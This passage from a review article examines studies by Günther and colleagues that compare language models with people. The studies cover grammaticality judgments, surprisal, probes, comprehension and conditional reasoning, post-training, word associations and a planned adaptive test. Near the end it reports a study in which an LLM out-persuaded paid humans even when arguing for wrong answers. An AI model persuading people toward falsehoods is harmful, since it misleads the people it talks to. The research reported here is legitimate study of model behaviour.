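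Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this into a theory. They assume that a speaker first has a message m and then puts it into words, making an error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, the probabilities are roughly:

- grammatical sentence: P(m) × (1 − ε)
- same message with one particular error: P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

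Dividing one by the other removes P(m), and the difference in surprisal is log(K/ε). A minimal pair therefore isolates the error if both sentences express the same message. In the invented figures, the messages account for about 40 and 60, and the errors add 5 and 6. Without the pairing, differences between messages can easily exceed the effect of an error. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns lower surprisal to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

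The theory predicts that cut-offs will work badly even for a model that has learned grammar. Hu and colleagues tested its predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English data, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored better than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The models got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

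This answers the cut-off argument well, because a test that a model with perfect grammar would also fail can't show that a model lacks grammar. The complaint about standards still partly holds, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, and surprisal alone gives no such judgment. An 80% score on pairs is also well below the near-perfect scores on the original 80 sentences.

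### Possible and impossible language

Minimal-pair tests usually contrast a good sentence with an ungrammatical one, so they can't show whether other kinds of oddity raise surprisal just as much. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), with Günther as last author, added sentences with other kinds of oddity in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. "Possible" here means that a sentence follows the grammar of its language, however strange its content.

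The revised version of the study covers eight open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and compared each with four variants. They expected the ungrammatical variant to raise surprisal most.

| Variant | Kind of change | Expected increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
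| "cold beer" | Less frequent phrase | Smallest | No reliable increase in any model |
| "cold tears" | Odd, but tears are drinkable | Third largest | Similar to "water cold" in seven models, larger in one |
| "cold laptops" | Doesn't fit the meaning | Second largest | Larger than "water cold" in all eight models |
| "water cold" | Ungrammatical | Largest | Larger than "cold beer" in all eight models |

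Leivada and colleagues conclude that high surprisal does not specifically indicate bad grammar. They compare it to a grimace at dinner, which may be caused by too much salt or too much oregano. A researcher who varies only the salt will not discover that oregano can have the same effect.

The result is convincing, but the theory of Hu and colleagues also predicts it. Craving cold laptops is a very improbable message, so its surprisal should be high. Under the theory, only pairs of sentences that share a message support conclusions about grammar, and only one of the four comparisons, "cold water" against "water cold", clearly meets that condition. In that comparison, every model assigned much higher surprisal to the ungrammatical version. Leivada and colleagues accept that models can tell well-formed from ill-formed sentences "to a good degree", but they attribute this to ill-formed sentences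 matching the training text poorly, not to knowledge of a rule.

Their experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It includes only one kind of grammatical error, an adjective after its noun, which a model could detect because the two words rarely occur in that order. The word order also isn't clearly wrong until the sentence ends, since it could continue correctly, as in "a glass of water cold enough to hurt". Errors that depend on words far apart would better test whether a model has learned a rule.

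Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem with surprisal by examining the models' internal activity. Both use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to sort sentences by the vectors a model computes for them. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, agree with Günther's side that sentence probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. They trained a probe on ordinary English sentences and on copies with words randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe did better than probability on standard grammar tests and worse on tests of whether a sentence is plausible, as expected if it detects grammar rather than meaning. The English-trained probe also worked in other languages. For Swedish sentences and the model Gemma-2-9B, it had an 83% chance of ranking a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one,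 compared with 66% for probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 open models. They took the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector points towards the grammatical side. To rule out probability as the explanation, they trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

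These probes classify single sentences, the task that Leivada, Günther and Dentella had set for surprisal. The models' vectors therefore contain information about grammaticality that their probabilities obscure. But the five models with the strongest signal averaged only about 67% in English with Li and Kim's probe. Researchers also needed labelled examples to find the signal, and neither study shows that the models use it when they write or answer questions.

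### Larger and newer models

An advantage of prompting is that people and models can take the same test. GPT-4's success with the changed prompt was the most direct challenge to the PNAS result. Günther, Leivada and Dentella went through the raw answers behind it and found that Hu and colleagues had counted an unrelated sentence followed by the letter C as a correct answer. Scoring such answers as wrong puts people ahead of both davinci models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still do better than the older models. The three researchers also suggested that the newer models might have seen the test sentences, which were online by then.

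Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) tested GPT-4 themselves in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, which appeared in PLoS ONE in 2025. To see whether larger models close the gap with people, they compared Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on four phenomena that had been hard for the earlier models, using the original question and ten repetitions. They took the results for people and for ChatGPT-3.5 from the PNAS study.

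| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Chance that an answer differs from the previous one | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Average deviations per sentence | 1.03 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people overall, but only because it got 93.5% of the grammatical sentences right. Its overall score implies that it got about 67% of the ungrammatical ones right, a lower share than people did. Dentella and colleagues write that GPT-4 does not share the other models' bias towards answering yes, since it did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. Yet these figures imply that it answered yes about 63% of the time, although only half of the sentences were grammatical. The difference in deviations between GPT-4 and people was not statistically reliable, and neither was the difference in accuracy when only the more common answer to each sentence counted.

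The researchers conclude that size helps but is unlikely by itself to remove the models' differences from people. Comparing three commercial models can't really test this because, as the study acknowledges, they also differ in training data and in how much human feedback they received. OpenAI has also never confirmed the study's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-4. The test sentences could have been in the training data of Bard and GPT-4, which the researchers tested in September 2023, after the materials were public. Testing the models on new sentences would settle whether this affected the results, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well above 67% on ungrammatical sentences.

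Johnsen (2025) also used prompting in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asking models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate sentences for two constructions that linguists treat as evidence of hierarchical structure. One is the inversion that turns a statement into a question. The ratings reliably separated grammatical from ungrammatical versions.

Some researchers think explicit judgments are the wrong test. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that five-year-olds speak well without being able to say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan, who co-wrote the 2024 objections, also reports that models trained only to predict text struggle to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless sentences on request. They can separate grammar from meaning after a little further training on instructions, even when the training examples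 contain no grammar judgments. This suggests that the extra training teaches models how to do the task more than it teaches them grammar.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada reply that this creates a paradox, because if a model's command of language is like a person's, a task that works for people should also work for the model. Their reply counts against the claim that models are human-like, which Hu and colleagues made. It counts less against the weaker claim that models have learned much of English grammar, since a system could know the grammar and still handle questions about it differently from people.

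The models that Günther and colleagues prompted in these studies all date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 English minimal pairs, each judged by about 20 people. They asked the models to choose the better sentence in each pair and compared the answers with the majority choice of the human judges.

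| Judge | Agreement with the human majority | Share of doubtful pairs detected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| The three models, choosing between sentences | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| The three models, rating each sentence separately | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

A pair is doubtful if at most half of the people preferred the sentence that the test's designers had marked as grammatical. For example, people were evenly split between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". When choosing between sentences, the models nearly always picked the one the designers had marked as grammatical. They are therefore very good at textbook grammar but poor at predicting where speakers will depart from it. Hu and colleagues had found this kind of variation in the PNAS data. There were only 19 doubtful pairs, so the detection rates are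 rough. The test pairs had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them.

When the models rated sentences separately, which is closer to the PNAS task, their agreement fell to roughly that of one person, partly because the scoring counted a tie on the five-point scale as a failure. Tang and Qu did not ask for yes-or-no judgments of whether single sentences are grammatical, and they did not repeat the questions, so their results don't show whether the yes-bias and the instability have gone. Some evidence suggests that biases of this kind persist. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), all 23 configurations of leading models favoured some feature of the answer format, such as the word "yes" or the option printed first. Those questions were about morality, though, and the format may affect a model's answers less when a sentence contains a clear grammatical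 error.

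## Comparing language models with people on meaning and reasoning

Critics of the grammar studies had objected that asking a model whether a sentence is correct tests its knowledge about language as well as its ability to use language. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to a chatbot's normal work. Seven models and 400 native English speakers read very short texts and answered a yes-or-no question about each.

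### Questions about short texts

The 40 texts contain common verbs and no negation, and each names three or five people. One reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models answered every question three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. Each person answered half the questions three times, in only one of these formats. The abstract reports 26,680 answers, but the figures in the methods add up to 25,680 (24,000 from people and 1,680 from models).

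| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | About 90% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 83% |
| Falcon | 66% |
| Llama 2 | 66% |
| Mixtral | At chance |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini | Not above chance |
| Bard | Below chance |

The models did better when they had to answer in one word, while people did equally well regardless of format. The models' answers were also less consistent than people's. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times for 83% of the questions, and Bard did so for 66%.

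Some of the long answers contained errors that a person would be unlikely to make. In one text, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. When the researchers asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini replied that it was impossible to say without more information, such as what John was reading.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand language the way people do. They suggest that the models lack a compositional operator, a mechanism that builds the meaning of a sentence from its words and structure, and reproduce patterns in their training text. They compare the models to a painter who can copy a face from photographs without knowing the person.

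The experiment gives little support for this cause, because many others could produce the same errors. GPT-4's score is also hard to explain if the model can't work out who did what to whom. Half of the correct answers were yes and half were no, so a model that ignored the text would get about 50% right.

### Does rereading help people?

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had scored higher because they could see the text while answering. In a preregistered study with 120 people, half saw the text and the question together, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. Everyone gave one-word answers.

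| | Correct one-word answers |
|---|---|
| People, able to reread | 85.2% |
| People, unable to reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| OpenAI's newer o1 model | 100% |

Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, since people mostly reread sentences they didn't understand. But that version also tests people's memory, while a model has the whole text available as it answers. The version with rereading is therefore the fairer comparison. In that version, people still did better than GPT-4, but by only four percentage points.

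The criticism of the answer key is stronger. Two fifths of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, it is reasonable to infer that Alice kissed Mary, but the key counts this as an error. People made more errors on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. The original study mentions this reading as a reason for people's errors, yet takes the models' errors as evidence that they lack understanding. Goldberg and colleagues also rescored the models' long answers and found that 25% of these answers had originally been scored ungenerously or wrongly.

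The result depends partly on whether researchers look at a model's written answers or at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, as in the dispute over grammar. Only 66% of Llama 2's written answers were right, although it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one for every question.

It remains true that most chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 made more mistakes than people on these questions and were less consistent. But the broader claim that language models cannot handle such texts no longer holds, because o1 got a perfect score. The questions were already online, so o1 might have been trained on them, though there is no direct evidence of this. Its perfect score also differs from human performance, since people made errors in both versions of the task.

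### The same questions in twelve languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, had native-speaking linguists adapt the 40 questions into eleven more languages. Günther is among the authors. They tested 40 people per language, 480 in all, and ran each of three models 40 times per language. Everyone answered in one word and could see the text while answering. These are the results for seven of the languages, as estimated by the study's statistical model:

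| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did reliably better than every model in every language, except for GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. None of the models did best in English, even though it usually makes up the largest share of their training text.

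However, Grok-3 gave more stable answers than people in nine languages, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in seven. Unstable answers were a main finding of Günther's earlier comparisons, but stability evidently depends on the model and its settings.

Moskvina and colleagues find that models did better in languages whose vocabulary is close to that of Spanish. Having many speakers helped more for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. These explanations are tentative, because twelve languages are very few for separating the effects of vocabulary, alphabet and number of speakers. The analysis also treats thousands of answers per language as separate evidence, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. The researchers chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing how well the models did in it.

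Unlike o1, none of the three models works through a problem at length before answering, and the instruction to answer in one word discourages them from doing so. The study therefore does not show whether models like o1 have the same trouble with Greek and Japanese.

### Conditional sentences

Understanding what people mean often requires going beyond what they literally say. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", people usually take her to mean that Paul gets the money only if he mows the lawn. But "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", which linguists call a biscuit conditional, suggests that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

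In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the sentence is true whatever q is, so it gives no information about q. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, with Günther as a co-author, used this case to separate three ways of interpreting a conditional:

| | Paul did not mow the lawn. Did he get €50? | John is not hungry. Is there pizza? |
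|---|---|---|
| Expected human answer | No | Yes |
| Strict logic | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| "If" always means "only if" as well | No | No |
| Share of people giving the expected answer | Over 88% | 57% |

The study covered Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, with 54 test items in each language. It had 313 participants after exclusions. The researchers tested 25 models in October and November 2025 and scored each answer against the expected one. The models did as well as people when p was true but were much less accurate when p was false.

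Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer to 97% of questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about pizza. The language made little difference.

Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to prefer the literal meaning to the one the context suggests. This explanation fits the twelve logical models but not the eight that read "only if" into every conditional, since that reading goes beyond the literal meaning.

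The scores also need careful interpretation, because "can't tell" counts as an error even though it is a defensible answer when the question begins "Based on what Mary says". People gave the expected answer about the pizza only 57% of the time, so a model that always gave it would score higher than people without answering as they do. The useful result is that people mostly distinguish the two kinds of sentence, while most of the models apply one rule to both.

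The study found no effect of whether a model was open or closed, how it was built, or whether its developers had trained it for reasoning. With 25 models, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and some of its labels are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model, although OpenAI built it as an ordinary chat model.

### Post-training and human-likeness

To make a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives correct answers. Nearly all the models in the comparisons above had been through both stages, so some of their differences from people could come from post-training rather than from learning language through text.

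In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-201 to test the effect of post-training on language models. Psych-201 contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, written out as text. Günther, Dentella and Leivada are among the paper's authors, and the collection includes data from Günther's studies of invented compounds, visual similarity, grammaticality and comprehension.

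The researchers gave each model the transcript of a session and measured its surprisal at the person's responses. Lower surprisal means the model predicts people's responses better. This method rewards a model for predicting both people's mistakes and their correct answers.

Post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

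The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language, the two areas in which Günther and his colleagues have compared models with people. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's habits and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. They rule out overconfident predictions as the only cause, because the post-trained models' most likely responses also matched people's less often than before post-training.

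The test favours base models in one respect, because they learn to continue transcripts, while assistants are meant for other tasks. Still, post-training need not make models less human-like. Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person.

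### Word associations and hidden states

Psychologists often infer how people organise word meanings from which words people associate with one another. Psychologists can't check the result directly, because nobody can read a person's word meanings from the brain. Researchers can check the method on language models, because they can record both a model's answers and its hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing a word.

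In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, with Günther as senior author, tested eight open models on 5,000 English nouns using two tasks. In forced choice, a model was given a noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. This took 313 rounds per noun, so that each noun was compared with every other noun once. In free association, the model listed five words it associated with a noun, 126 times per noun. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

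For each task, the researchers counted how often a model gave each response to each noun. Two nouns are similar by this measure if they lead to similar responses, which a cosine can express. The researchers then correlated these similarities with those between the hidden states for the same pairs of nouns, and did the same with several other sources of word similarity:

| Similarities compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
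|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT word vectors | 0.11 |

A model's choices therefore contain information about its internal representations, but how much depends heavily on the kind of task. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to its limited set of responses. In free association, two related nouns may produce lists with few words in common, which leaves little to compare. Another possible reason is that in forced choice the model directly selects related words, which is closer to the measure used for the hidden states.

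Forced choice adds only a little once the other models are taken into account. When the researchers predicted the hidden-state similarities of new words from FastText, BERT and the other models, they explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding forced choice and free association raised this to 58.7%. The result gives psychologists a reason to be cautious about free association, a popular way to map people's word meanings. It doesn't show that the method works equally poorly for people, whose associations may depend on their word meanings in other ways.

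### A planned adaptive test

All these studies give every model the same questions. This gets expensive as the number of models and benchmarks grows, and many of the questions provide little information because nearly every model answers them correctly. Günther's project in the DFG's priority programme on language models addresses these problems. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *A multidimensional adaptive test for the psychometric assessment of LLM capabilities*, the project runs from June 2026 to May 2029.

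The project borrows item response theory from the design of psychological tests. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. A question's information about θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.5.

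Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and two questions both have a discrimination of 1.5. If the first has a difficulty of 1, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.56. If the second has a difficulty of −2, P is about 0.99 and the information is 0.024, so it would take about 23 questions this easy to give as much information as one whose difficulty matches the model's ability.

The team plans to give a varied set of benchmark questions to a sample of models and use the models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. An adaptive test can then choose each question based on a model's previous answers, and stop when the estimate of the model's ability, θ, is precise enough. "Multidimensional" means that θ becomes several numbers, one for each ability, such as language processing or problem solving. The team wants to add new questions over time and remove those that no longer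 distinguish between models.

The method assumes that a question is about equally difficult for all models of the same ability. This assumption may fail if some models have seen the question in training, or if a new generation learns differently. The correlation of 0.74 between models' hidden states also suggests that models are less independent of one another than people are, so a large sample of them may contain less information than its size implies.

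### Positions on language understanding

Günther's published views on whether LLMs understand language appear in co-authored papers. There appears to be no publicly available interview or recorded talk in which Günther alone discusses the question, so it is unclear how closely these papers reflect Günther's own view.

*A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Leivada, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), which Günther co-wrote for a Royal Society journal, examines the claims that LLMs use language as humans do and that they are a major advance in understanding the cognitive and even neural basis of language. It distinguishes systems that help explain human language from powerful tools that do not, and argues that current models still lack key human abilities.

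Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, again including Günther, take a stronger position in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025). They argue that deep learning is "hitting a wall" in combining words into structured meanings, and that more computing power alone will not overcome it. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high at least 26 prompts, each repeated three times. The model could count the letters in "strawberry", but when asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange, grammatical one. It correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical sentences in one list but also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical, the opposite of the yes-bias in the PNAS study.

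These results are too thin to support such a general conclusion. The researchers call the study preliminary and point to its small samples. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, the researchers count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul could be a pet or robot offered as a prize. They mark the model wrong for accepting "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but when Goldberg and colleagues asked people about a very similar sentence, the average rating was on the grammatical side of the scale.

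Günther and Leivada also contributed to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which compared an LLM with people paid to persuade others during an online quiz. The LLM was more successful, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. An earlier version had the broader title *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The newer, narrower title fits the wider evidence better, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies disagree on whether LLMs or people persuade better, and that much of the disagreement depends on the context.

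The persuasion result is compatible with the papers on understanding. A model can produce convincing arguments without processing language as people do, just as o1 can answer every comprehension question correctly without making the mistakes people make. But the persuasion result is evidence against using errors on short puzzles to judge what models can do with language in general.
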